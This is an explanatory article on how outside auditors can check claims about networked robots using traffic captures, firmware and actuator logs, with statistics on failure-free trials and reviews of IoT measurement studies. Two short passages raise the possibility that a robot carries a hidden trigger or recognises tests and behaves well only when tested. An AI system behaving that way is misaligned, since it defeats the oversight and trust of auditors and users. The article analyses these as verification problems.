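# Auditing robots from the outside: what network traffic, firmware and actuator logs can verify

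## Where a robot's computing happens and what an outsider can observe

A networked robot senses its surroundings, computes what to do, moves, and exchanges data with computers elsewhere. An outside auditor, who may be a buyer, a university researcher or a regulator, examines such a robot once it is in use, without the maker's cooperation. The evidence comes from the data the robot sends over a network, the software stored in it, and the records of its movements.

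How much that evidence can show depends first on where the robot does its computing. One robot may decide everything on its own processor while another streams its camera images to a distant data centre. The two can look identical as they carry a cup across a kitchen, but their network traffic and the contents of their storage chips will differ a good deal.

### From camera to motor

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes robots as networks in which sensors send data to computers, computers send commands to actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement), and measurements flow back. Mayoral-Vilches took apart a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree that has 43 independently movable axes. Its main board, behind the chest plate, has an eight-core processor, memory, a flash storage chip, a shielded Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module, and the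 power electronics that drive the motors. The board runs Linux and 22 services, including ones that estimate the body's posture and movement, control motion, and manage the hands, speech, the phone link and software updates.

*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies of humanoid security, divides the same machinery into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware (the software that carries messages between programs), decision-making, application, and the social interface where people talk to the robot. A request for a cup enters at the social interface and ends as movement in the physical layer.

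Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the steps between instruction and movement in the AI model that drives the American company's humanoids. A slow network called System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, which in one of Figure's examples includes "Pick up the cups", and outputs a goal as a string of numbers. System 1 combines that goal with images from the head and palm cameras, fingertip sensor readings and the measured position of every joint, and produces a target for each joint 200 times a second. System 0, a smaller network with 10 million parameters, turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the body balanced. A motor controller then converts each command into electric current, the joint moves, sensors measure its new position, and the loop repeats. A robot's policy is the trained model or ordinary code that turns sensor readings into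 movements in this way.

In Figure's main demonstration, the robot took four minutes and 61 actions to unload and reload a dishwasher. At the stated rates, it would have produced 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of actuator commands, or about 3,900 sets of actuator commands per action. A loop that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond per cycle, while a round trip to a distant server commonly takes tens of milliseconds. The fastest part of the control therefore has to run inside the robot in practically any design. On the G1, programs exchange much of their data through shared memory on the board, so a bystander recording network traffic could not capture those messages.

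Slower and bulkier messages, such as spoken requests, pictures of the room, plans, status reports and new software, can travel over a network. One robot can combine on-board and remote computing. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches found that the motion controller used about one and a half processor cores on board, while the conversation program kept a connection open to an outside server.

### How a message leaves the robot

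Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that usually hold no more than about 1,500 bytes and carry the addresses of the sender and receiver. Sending one compressed photograph may take a hundred packets. A flow is the series of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection.

To connect to a server it knows by name, a robot first looks up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Many devices send these lookups unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read the names. The connection that follows is usually encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web pages. TLS hides the contents of the packets but leaves their sizes, times, directions and destinations visible. This visible information is called traffic metadata.

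Telemetry is the status data that a device sends to its maker or operator. Robots often send it by publish-and-subscribe messaging, in which a program publishes each message under a topic, such as battery level, and every program subscribed to that topic receives a copy. The G1 uses a standard called DDS for this messaging internally and a protocol called MQTT between the robot and the cloud. In MQTT, a central server called the broker passes messages on to subscribers. An observer beside the robot can see the traffic to the broker but can't see who the subscribers are.

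The contents of telemetry vary by maker. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated in January 2026, describes two streams of data from the company's four-legged robot. Performance metrics include the serial number, how far the robot has walked, how often it has fallen or collided, and how many waypoints its maps hold. These metrics are sent automatically whenever the robot, its control tablet or the fleet software has an internet connection, though owners of the Enterprise version can switch them off. Service logs contain raw sensor data, which may include images and sound. They are sent only if the owner has agreed to automatic sending or sends them manually.

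Firmware is the software stored on a device that runs its hardware. Here, a robot's firmware means its whole software image, including the operating system. An over-the-air update is a change to that software that the maker sends over the network after the robot is sold. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. They are stored as files on the robot or on a server, depending on where the model runs.

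### On board, in the cloud, or in someone else's hands

Figure is the clearest case of a company running its policy on the robot. In February 2025 it wrote in *Helix* that its model "runs entirely onboard" the robot's low-power graphics processors. The later Helix 02 announcement is less explicit. It describes the dishwasher run as working "entirely from onboard sensors", which identifies the source of the inputs but not where the computing happens. Google DeepMind also has a model that runs on the robot, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, but so far offers it only to selected testers. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that such a model is needed because many robots have to work without network delay or without any connection.

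If the policy runs on the robot itself, the robot can carry a cup from table to sink without sending a single packet outside the house. Recorded traffic then contains telemetry, updates and perhaps a voice service, but not the decisions about movement. The policy's weights are in the robot's storage, however, and an auditor may be able to read them if the maker has not encrypted them. An auditor can also disconnect every network link and see whether the robot still moves the cup. If it does, it did not need a remote computer for that task, though it might still use one when connected.

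In the cloud arrangement, a planner on a distant server decides the steps and the robot carries them out. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, demonstrate this with Spot, which fetches a snack on a spoken request. Developers reach the planning model through Google's programming interface, so the planning runs on Google's machines. The model receives streamed video, audio or text from the robot's side and calls functions to navigate and move the arm. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model accepts text, images, video and audio and returns only text. Lower-level software produces the motor commands.

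When a robot's planner runs on a remote server, an outsider can learn more from the network traffic and less from the device. The robot uploads live video and receives short replies for about as long as the task lasts, and this pattern is easy to spot. An observer can tell that the robot relies on a remote service, and often who runs it, though TLS hides the images and instructions. Reading the robot's storage chip would reveal the code that calls the planner but not the planner's weights. The company that runs the server can also replace the model without changing anything on the robot, so two firmware readings a month apart could match exactly even though the robot's behaviour had changed.

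People can control NEO, a home humanoid robot from the company 1X, from a distance (teleoperation). 1X's *NEO* describes the robot as autonomous by default. For a chore it does not know, the owner can schedule a 1X Expert, an employee who guides it remotely. Owners can also pilot it themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality device. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO is teleoperated only on request. These sources describe a product on its way to customers. In 2026, 1X was planning its first deliveries to private buyers for the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

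A teleoperated robot has to send video to its operator and receive commands, which need much less bandwidth. According to NEO's published specifications, its two cameras have 8.85 megapixels each and run at up to 90 frames a second. At one byte per pixel, that makes nearly 13 gigabits a second, far more than a household connection carries. Any remote view therefore has to be heavily compressed or sent at a lower resolution or frame rate, and even then it is likely to be the largest thing the robot sends. NEO has 75 degrees of freedom, including its hands. If an operator's station sent a four-byte target for each of them 200 times a second (Figure's rate, used here for scale), the commands would take about half a megabit a second.

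Robots directed by a cloud planner and robots teleoperated by a person both send heavy video and receive light messages. An observer who sees this pattern can reasonably conclude that something remote is involved, but will find it much harder to tell whether it is a person. The firmware may help, since it can contain a teleoperation program, but finding the program does not show that anyone used it at a given time.

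A robot can also switch between arrangements. NEO may run on its own processor all morning and under an Expert's guidance for an hour after lunch. Hansen and Xu report tests in which their planner chose the steps and a human operator, replacing the lower-level action model, made the movements. An audit therefore has to examine a claim such as "this robot is autonomous" for a particular task at a particular time.

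### At the router, the storage chip and the log file

An observer can record a robot's network traffic at the router, which connects the home or office network to the internet. This captures every packet that passes through the router, without opening the robot or changing its behavior. However, some data may bypass the router. NEO has a 5G radio as well as Wi-Fi, and anything it sends over the mobile network does not pass through the owner's router. Spot does not need internet access. Boston Dynamics asks owners without a connection to link the tablet to the robot from time to time, which transfers diagnostic data, and then to connect the tablet to the internet. A recording of the robot's own connection would miss that upload.

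An auditor can read a robot's firmware from its storage chip or from a copy obtained another way, such as an update file. The robot can be switched off while this is done. The auditor can see which programs exist, which servers are listed in their settings, and what the code would do under given conditions. Encryption may hide part of the contents, as it did for some of the G1's configuration files. An analysis of one version may also not hold for the next. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, promise a machine that "grows in abilities with every software update".

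Of the sources available to an outside observer, actuator logs are the closest to the robot's movement. System 0 in Figure's design takes in joint state and body motion and outputs actuator commands. A timestamped log of these would let an auditor compare what the policy commanded with what the joints did. The log alone would not show why the policy issued a command or whether a person was directing the robot. Access to logs is often difficult. Spot's owner can read performance metrics through a documented interface or the tablet app, but Boston Dynamics encrypts the service logs, and only its own technicians can open them. Even when a log is readable, the robot's own software produced it, so an auditor has to rely on the maker's code to have recorded the movement correctly.

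### Outside is not the same as black-box

"Outside" and "black-box" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. An outside auditor works without the maker's help. Black-box observation is a method in which the observer sees only what goes into a system and what comes out.

Recording traffic at the router and filming the robot while it fetches the cup are outside, black-box methods. Reading the storage chip is also an outside method, since the maker need not agree or even know, but it is not black-box because it examines the device's internals. A maker may instead lend a robot to a test laboratory that sets it tasks and scores the results. This method is black-box, since the laboratory sees only behaviour, but it is not an outside method because the maker cooperates. Whether reading a log is black-box depends on how the auditor gets it. A file that the robot exports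 to its owner is one of its outputs, but copying the same file off the chip involves reading the internals.

A black-box observer learns only about the situations that arose during the recording. If the robot treats a red cup differently from every other cup and nobody hands it a red one, the traffic and video won't show the difference. An auditor with access to the code can also check how it handles cases that have never happened. A neural network's weights are harder to read than code, and weight-level inspection, the testing or analysis of a model with full access to its weights and internal activity, is a separate discipline. Whether an outside auditor can attempt it depends on where the computing happens. If the policy runs on the robot, the weights are in the buyer's house, possibly encrypted. If the planner runs on Google's servers, its weights stay there and the auditor would have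 to ask Google for access.

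## What it means to verify a claim about a robot

An auditor with a traffic recording, a copy of the firmware or a movement log still needs a definite claim to check it against. Five claims cover much of what buyers and regulators want to know about a robot:

- It sends no audio or video unless asked.
- It acts by itself and not under a remote operator.
- It never exceeds a stated force or speed near people.
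- It runs the software version that the buyer or regulator approved.
- It contains no hidden trigger, meaning a rare input that makes it behave in a way it otherwise does not.

These claims all need tighter wording before anyone can test them. Spot's owner can agree once to send service logs automatically, and those logs may include images. Whether an upload ten months later still counts as "asked" is debatable. A force limit has to specify what distance counts as "near" and what duration it applies to, since a knock lasting a few milliseconds can peak far above a steady push.

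The phrase "by itself" is also unclear. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, lets its cars ask a human agent for information about a confusing scene. It maintains that the cars are still autonomous and cites an outside audit against industry practice. Someone who counts any human input during a trip as remote operation would disagree, even if both sides accepted the same record of every message to and from the car.

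### One counterexample is enough

A claim that a robot never does something covers its whole working life, including the future. One recording of a robot sending video out of the house when nobody had asked it for anything refutes the privacy claim that it never does this. A thousand days without such a transmission don't prove the claim, because the robot could still send video unprompted the next day.

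Even refuting a claim takes some care. To show that the robot sent video unasked, an auditor needs ground truth (an independent record of what happened), in this case what people in the house requested and when. The auditor also has to account for measurement error. If a force sensor is accurate to within 10%, a reading of 160 newtons is compatible with a true force of about 145, so it does not refute a claimed limit of 150, though a reading of 200 would.

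The claim about the software version is easier to settle, because it concerns the robot's state at one moment. If an auditor could read all of the robot's storage and compare it byte for byte with the approved image, a match would prove the claim for that moment, but an over-the-air update could change the software overnight.

Cutting every network link while a robot performs a task can prove that it did that task autonomously. No number of unassisted chores can prove that the robot does all its work autonomously, but a single session with an operator disproves that claim.

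The claim that a robot has no hidden triggers is hard to prove or refute. A single working trigger would refute it, but ordinary use seldom produces the rare input that would reveal one.

### What a clean record is worth

Trials without a failure cannot prove that a robot never fails, but they can support an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose a robot hands a cup to a person 1,000 times in a test, and the force stays under the limit every time. If the handovers are independent and each has a chance *p* of exceeding the limit, the chance of *n* handovers in a row without exceeding it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

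With *p* at 1%, a run of 1,000 clean handovers would happen about once in 23,000 attempts, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. With *p* at 0.1%, the same run would happen 37% of the time and would surprise nobody. The usual convention draws the line at the value of *p* for which a clean record has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

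Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who report operations without complications. They credit it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with the data ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

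Such a 95% bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. The probability that the robot's failure rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor knew about the robot beforehand.

At a rate of 0.3%, a robot that hands over 50 objects a day would exceed the force limit about once a week, and 10,000 such robots would exceed it 1,500 times a day in total. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need three million handovers within the limit, which would take one robot 164 years at that pace.

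Robot research often relies on far fewer trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the world, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate. The rule of three would give 85%, but the survey uses a stricter two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. A tester needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. An owner who suspects that an update has made a robot clumsier will rarely run that many.

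If one of the 1,000 handovers exceeds the limit, the claim that the robot never exceeds it is false. But the bound on the rate rises only from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or from 0.3% to 0.47%, so a maker who promised a rate below 0.5% could still be right.

### When the trials are unlike the home

The derivation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure as the use the auditor cares about. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states this condition formally by requiring that the test environments be independent random draws from the distribution of environments in which the evaluator wants to know the robot's performance. A thousand handovers to the same adult in the same bright laboratory are draws from a much narrower distribution, so they support a bound of 0.3% for that adult in that room but no bound for a child who grabs the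 cup early.

Testers can measure this kind of sensitivity directly. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, tests fourteen policies on the same 8,000 pairs of cases. Each pair has an unchanged version and one in which an event alters the situation. One of its measures is the share of pairs in which a policy completes the unchanged version but fails the altered one.

Independence can fail as well. The trials in a series may share a setup or an operator, as *Physical AI* points out, and a robot that runs without a break carries its condition from one trial into the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much this matters. Their model has two parameters, the overall failure rate *x* and the chance λ that another failure follows a failure. The probability of *n* clean tests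 is

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))^(*n* − 1)

When λ equals *x*, a failure doesn't change the chance of failing the next test, and the expression reduces to the (1 − *x*)^*n* behind the rule of three. If a robot fails 1% of the time and its failures come in runs averaging ten, perhaps because low sun blinds a camera for a few minutes, λ is 0.9. The robot then has a 36% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, against 0.004% if its failures were independent. If λ is 1, the chance is 99% for any number of tests, because a robot that passes the first test passes all the others.

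*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that assuming test results are independent, when they may be clustered, makes little or no difference to an assessment in some scenarios and far too much difference to ignore in others. In some cases, a record without failures even gives less confidence than a record with failures. One possible explanation is that strongly clustered failures tend to produce long runs of successes, while an isolated failure is evidence against clustering.

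The record may also be too coarse to verify the claim. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. In their constructed example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could tell only that the number of missed hazards was between zero and four. They show that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The same would apply to a household robot whose log counted emergency stops without recording whether anyone was in the way.

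If a robot can recognise a test, its failure rate in testing may be zero whatever its rate in the home, and more trials of the same kind won't help. A hidden trigger can also go unnoticed in a robot that behaves the same way in tests as in the home. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so 1,000 random ones have about one chance in a billion of including it. If a tester tried 1,000 and saw no failures, they could correctly conclude from the rule of three that random speech sets off the behaviour less than 0.3% of the time, but a person who knew the words could set it off every time.

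### Driving to safety

In a classic application of this arithmetic, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

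That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more frequent. Showing that a fleet matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would take 3.9 million injury-free miles, which a hundred cars could drive in two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety with regard to deaths and injuries by test-driving alone.

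One reply is that nobody starts from total ignorance. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) let the assessor state a limited belief about the car before the road test, then calculate the lowest confidence in its safety that is consistent with that belief and the test results. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, well above RAND's figure. This prior confidence comes from evidence about the design, such as verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car. An outside auditor, who sees little of the maker's design evidence, will usually be closer to the 10% case.

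Zhao and colleagues also calculate how far a new software version must drive after the old one has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million more. At 80% confidence it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Robots that receive frequent updates face the same problem, though often with less demanding targets. For a target of one failure per 1,000 miles, the strong prior belief reduces the requirement to less than 1,000 miles, while RAND's method requires two to three times as many.

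The software researcher Derek Jones raised another objection, about fleet size, in a mailing-list exchange in December 2025. He called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a large fleet can show that a car already in mass use has been safe enough, but Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could know that before allowing mass use. Strigini accepted that their assumption of an unchanging car in unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but he thinks the calculation is useful because it shows how weak a claim is even under ideal conditions.

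Waymo's record illustrates both sides of this trade-off. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. Waymo still considers that distance too short for a statistical test of fatalities and does not report them separately. For fatal and serious-injury crashes combined, it reports a rate 95% below the human benchmark, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Less severe crashes are even easier to compare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

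These results are good evidence that the service has been safer than human driving where it operates. They are weaker evidence about any particular version of the software, because most of Waymo's analyses pool the miles from all releases. The company uses a separate internal process to approve each new release.

### What a byte count can rule out

An auditor can verify some claims from network traffic without repeated trials. A byte is eight bits, so *B* bytes carry at most 8*B* bits of information. If the robot sent fewer bits in a day than a day of video requires, it did not send a day of video. This holds even if the traffic is encrypted, because encryption does not make data smaller.

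A robot that uploads 5 megabytes (40 million bits) in 24 hours averages 463 bits a second. That is about 58 bytes, less than half of one text message, and too little for recognisable continuous video. The table shows what would fit, using typical round figures for each kind of data.

| Content | Data rate | Size of one hour | Amount that fits in 5 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 1 megabit per second | 450 megabytes | 40 seconds |
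| Small, blurry video | 100 kilobits per second | 45 megabytes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Compressed speech | 6 kilobits per second | 2.7 megabytes | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Text transcript of speech | 150 words per minute, 6 bytes per word | 54 kilobytes | 93 hours |

The robot could therefore have sent a short video clip or nearly two hours of recorded conversation. It could also have sent a transcript of every word spoken in the house. Even if people had talked around the clock, the transcript would have taken up about a quarter of the upload, or less if compressed. A robot with a capable model on board can also describe in a sentence what its camera sees. Such a robot could send no audio or video, as promised, and still pass on much of what the household said and did. A buyer who cares about that needs a claim that also covers transcripts and descriptions.

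The bound applies only to the traffic that the auditor counted. A robot may have a second route, such as NEO's 5G radio, or it may store a recording and upload it the following week. A strict calculation would also include the small amount of information that packet timing can carry. A large upload does not prove that the robot sent video, since maps and diagnostic logs can also be large. The same arithmetic applies to the byte counts that researchers have published for the G1.

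### Could, did and would

The five claims mix capabilities, behaviour and dispositions. A capability is something the robot could do, its behaviour is what it did in a particular period, and a disposition is what it would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A robot that has never pushed anyone too hard may still be disposed to do so when a child pulls at its arm.

Hardware and firmware are the main evidence of a robot's capability. A camera, a network link and a program that streams images show that a robot could send video, but not that it ever did. Traffic recordings, movement logs and outside measurements are evidence of its behaviour, and a single instance of a behaviour also proves the capability. However, a month without any video upload does not show that the robot is unable to send video.

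Proof that a robot lacks a capability is especially valuable because it applies to the robot's future behavior as well as its past. An arm whose motors can push with at most 100 newtons will not exceed 150 in a steady push, whatever its policy commands. A collision could exert more force, because impact force also depends on the arm's speed and mass. A buyer who can confirm a physical limit like the motors' strength needs far fewer trials than one who has to trust the software.

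Dispositions are harder to establish. Auditors can use repeated trials to estimate how often a robot would fail in circumstances like those of the test. For other circumstances, they need evidence from the robot's code or, where a neural network produces the behaviour, from the model weights. The claim that a robot contains no hidden trigger is entirely about disposition, so a week of clean traffic and movement records provides very little evidence for it.

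The software version is a fact about the robot's present state and belongs to none of these categories, but it determines how long the other evidence stays relevant. Handover trials run on last month's software are direct evidence about the robot as it was then. According to *Physical AI*, even changing how often the controller runs, or how much recent sensor history the policy receives, alters the system under evaluation. An auditor who can't tell which version a robot is running can't be sure that any earlier test still applies.

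## Measuring what a connected device sends and to whom

To check the claim that a robot sends no audio or video unless asked, an auditor has to record the robot's traffic and work out who received it. Researchers developed the standard method on televisions, cameras, speakers and other connected household devices, known as the Internet of Things (IoT). Hardly any of the devices they measured were robots, but the recording works the same way because a robot's packets also pass through a router.

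### The gateway method

*Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (Ren, Dubois and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method, and later work has built on the study. The researchers put 46 devices in a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston and 35 in one at Imperial College London. Twenty-six models were in both laboratories, so the 81 devices covered 55 models. In each laboratory, every device reached the internet through a gateway computer, which saved a copy of every packet in a separate file for each device.

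A recording is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the device was doing at the time. The researchers therefore made three kinds of recording under controlled conditions:

- **Power-on.** They cut a device's electricity, restored it and recorded for two minutes without touching anything, at least three times per device.
- **Interaction.** They waited until the device had been on for two minutes, started recording, performed one action such as switching on a light, and kept recording for 5 to 15 seconds afterwards. They labelled each file with the action. Scripts on phones and a synthetic voice repeated most actions at least 30 times, and people performed the rest by hand at least three times.
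- **Idle.** They left the devices alone for about eight hours a night, for a week in each laboratory.

An auditor needs to repeat each action because the device also sends unrelated packets, for instance to set its clock. Traffic that recurs across runs probably comes from the action.

The study comprised 487 power-on experiments and 34,099 interactions, plus 112 idle hours across both laboratories, so each device was idle for only about 56 hours. For half of that time, its traffic went out through the other laboratory's country to test whether location made a difference. A 56-hour recording would have about a one-in-three chance of capturing an upload that happened once a week at a random hour, and recordings made only at night would miss an upload scheduled for noon.

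The Boston laboratory was furnished as a studio flat, and 36 staff and students from the university used it as they liked for six months. They stored food in the smart fridge, did their laundry and set off the cameras by walking past. These traffic recordings had no labels, so the researchers asked people what they had done and checked the devices' logs and notifications.

A recording of a device's network traffic shows the first destination, time and size of every packet, but not what an encrypted packet contained, why the device sent it or what the recipient did with it.

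### Whose server is it?

To identify the organisation behind each destination, Ren and colleagues looked for the name that the device had requested from DNS before connecting. If there was none, they looked for a server name in the opening messages of the connection, which are often readable even when the rest is encrypted. They then looked up the organisation in registration records. They classed it as a first party if it was the maker or a related company, as a support party if it sold computing or content delivery capacity, and otherwise as a third party, a group that includes advertising and analytics companies.

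"Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices" found that 72 of the 81 devices contacted at least one party other than the maker. Most of these destinations belonged to support parties, companies that rent computing to the makers. The American devices contacted 98 support-party destinations and 7 third-party ones, and the British devices contacted 87 and 5. Amazon's servers received traffic from 31 of the 46 American devices, largely because so many makers rent space there. Nearly all the televisions contacted Netflix, which is harder to explain because nobody had set up a Netflix account on any of them.

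If a device sends data to a server rented from Amazon, the auditor can identify Amazon as the server's owner, but not always the company renting it. If the maker then passes data from its own server to an advertiser, the recording will not show that transfer because it does not go through the gateway.

Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, repeated the measurement with 77 devices from 38 brands sold in China. They report that 99.75% of the traffic stayed in the country, but give 97% in their comparison with other regions. By contrast, about 70% of the traffic from the British devices went abroad.

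A device can have harmless reasons to contact a foreign server. Of the Chinese devices, 29 contacted time servers across 12 countries, presumably to set their clocks, and Google's DNS service was the most common foreign destination. Other contacts remain unexplained. A Xiaomi speaker and cameras from four other brands all contacted the website of the search company Baidu. They may only have been testing their internet connection, but a list of destinations isn't enough to confirm that.

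Counts of third parties are hard to compare across studies. Jin and colleagues consulted the makers' privacy documents and counted a company as a third party if they could not place it. They give an average of 1.71 third parties per device in China, against 0.15 for the American devices in the earlier study. But the American figure matches 7 different destinations divided by 46 devices, which counts a company only once even if ten televisions contact it, so the real gap is probably smaller.

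### What devices did when nobody was using them

With enough labelled recordings, researchers can train a program to recognise an action from the sizes and timing of packets. The next section covers whether this works for a robot's movements. Ren and colleagues could reliably infer behaviour for 30 of the 81 devices, counting those with an F1 score above 0.75. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the program misses actions and when it reports ones that did not happen. Mandalari, one of the researchers, summarises the work in *How Consumer IoT Devices Expose Information* and gives a much higher figure, 89%, which counts every device with at least one recognisable activity.

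The researchers then ran their most accurate programs on the idle recordings, where they expected to find no actions. A Zmodo video doorbell produced traffic matching that of someone moving in front of it 1,845 times in 28 hours, or more than once a minute. Many other devices appeared to be switching on, but the laboratories' network logs showed that they had lost their Wi-Fi connection and rejoined. There was no such record for the doorbell. Something in the room may have triggered it, it may have been sending pictures by design, or the program may have been wrong.

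The six-month study gave clearer answers because the researchers could try to reproduce what they saw in the traffic by testing the devices. They confirmed that the Zmodo doorbell uploaded snapshots whenever someone moved in front of it, which its maker had not documented. They also confirmed that a Ring doorbell recorded video whenever someone moved in front of it, which was disclosed only in the fine print of the privacy policy.

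### Why researchers seldom open encrypted connections

An auditor who controls the gateway can try to read encrypted traffic by inserting an intercepting proxy, a computer that poses as the server to the device and as the device to the server. To prevent this, a server proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document normally signed by a trusted authority. The proxy has no genuine certificate for that server, so a device that checks properly will end the connection.

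Ren and colleagues tried interception in preliminary work and decided against it. It failed most of the time, and revealed little more useful information when it succeeded. It also made devices malfunction, so the recordings no longer showed their normal behaviour. This could be a serious problem with a robot that loses contact with its remote planner, because it may stop, retry or fall back on a simpler program. The auditor would then be measuring a fault that the audit had caused.

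Interception also failed for most servers in a later study, which fits the earlier experience that it mostly doesn't work. Jin and colleagues presented false certificates to 40 devices as they reconnected to 106 servers. The attempt worked for only 38 of the servers, though 23 of the devices had at least one connection that carried on as normal. The decrypted traffic included device logs, information on whether a device was linked to an account, and what may have been a secret key. The researchers reported the flaw to the makers.

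Interception therefore reveals most about the devices with the worst security. If a robot rejects the proxy, its owner learns that it has some protection against eavesdroppers, but not what it sends to its maker.

Where interception works, researchers can ask more precise questions. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) uses a proxy to study apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset and compares the data they collect with their privacy policies and privacy labels. It treats neither as ground truth, because developers write both.

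All 81 devices in the 2019 study sent at least one unencrypted flow, which an auditor can read directly, though few of these flows contained anything personal. The worst case was a Xiaomi camera that sent the date, the hour, its hardware identifier and a video unencrypted each time it detected motion.

Even telling whether traffic is encrypted can be difficult. Standard software could not classify 46% of the traffic in the two laboratories. Ren and colleagues then measured how random the bytes looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Encrypted web traffic averaged 0.85 and ordinary text 0.55 or less. But unencrypted video scored 0.87, because compression also makes data look random. A high score would therefore not show that video from a robot's cameras was encrypted.

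### How long a measurement stays valid

Jin and colleagues recorded each device through setup, use, idling and removal from its owner's account. The devices contacted the widest range of foreign services during setup, so an auditor who starts recording after a robot is installed may miss destinations that it contacts only once. Ten devices received firmware updates. The updates hardly changed where these devices sent data, but three of the devices switched from their makers' own encryption schemes to TLS. The recordings total 108 hours, less than an hour and a half per device, which is enough to list the usual destinations but too little to rule out a daily upload.

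In an office with dozens of machines, an auditor also has to know which traffic belongs to the robot. For *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026), Ciechonski, Palmese and colleagues repeatedly switched 37 devices off and on and trained a program to identify them from the traffic that followed. Average accuracy was between 98% and 99% with recordings of 10 to 105 seconds, and longer recordings did not consistently improve it. Most errors involved mistaking a device for another from the same maker or for one that relied on similar cloud services.

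These figures are averages over 37 separate yes-or-no tests, one for each device, of whether the traffic came from that device. Picking the right device out of 37 would be harder. The devices were also in one laboratory, ran a fixed set of firmware versions and were not disguised. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) addresses changing traffic. It trains and tunes its programs on three months of recordings from 21 types of device and evaluates them on the following two years.

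Owners can do some of this measurement themselves with IoT Inspector, a free program that lists the domains that the devices in a home contact, the countries involved and how often the devices communicate with advertising and tracking services. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) surveyed volunteers who had joined a waiting list for the program and then used it. They may be more interested in privacy than most buyers, but their devices were in ordinary use, unlike those in a laboratory.

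### Testing a maker's claim by comparison

Researchers can often test a specific claim by changing one condition and comparing the traffic, without reading its content. Makers of smart speakers, for example, say that a speaker sends audio only after it hears a wake word such as "Alexa". Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Speakers Are All Ears* by playing 134 hours of television dialogue, over a million words, to seven speakers. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, and used the subtitles to exclude moments when a character said the wake word.

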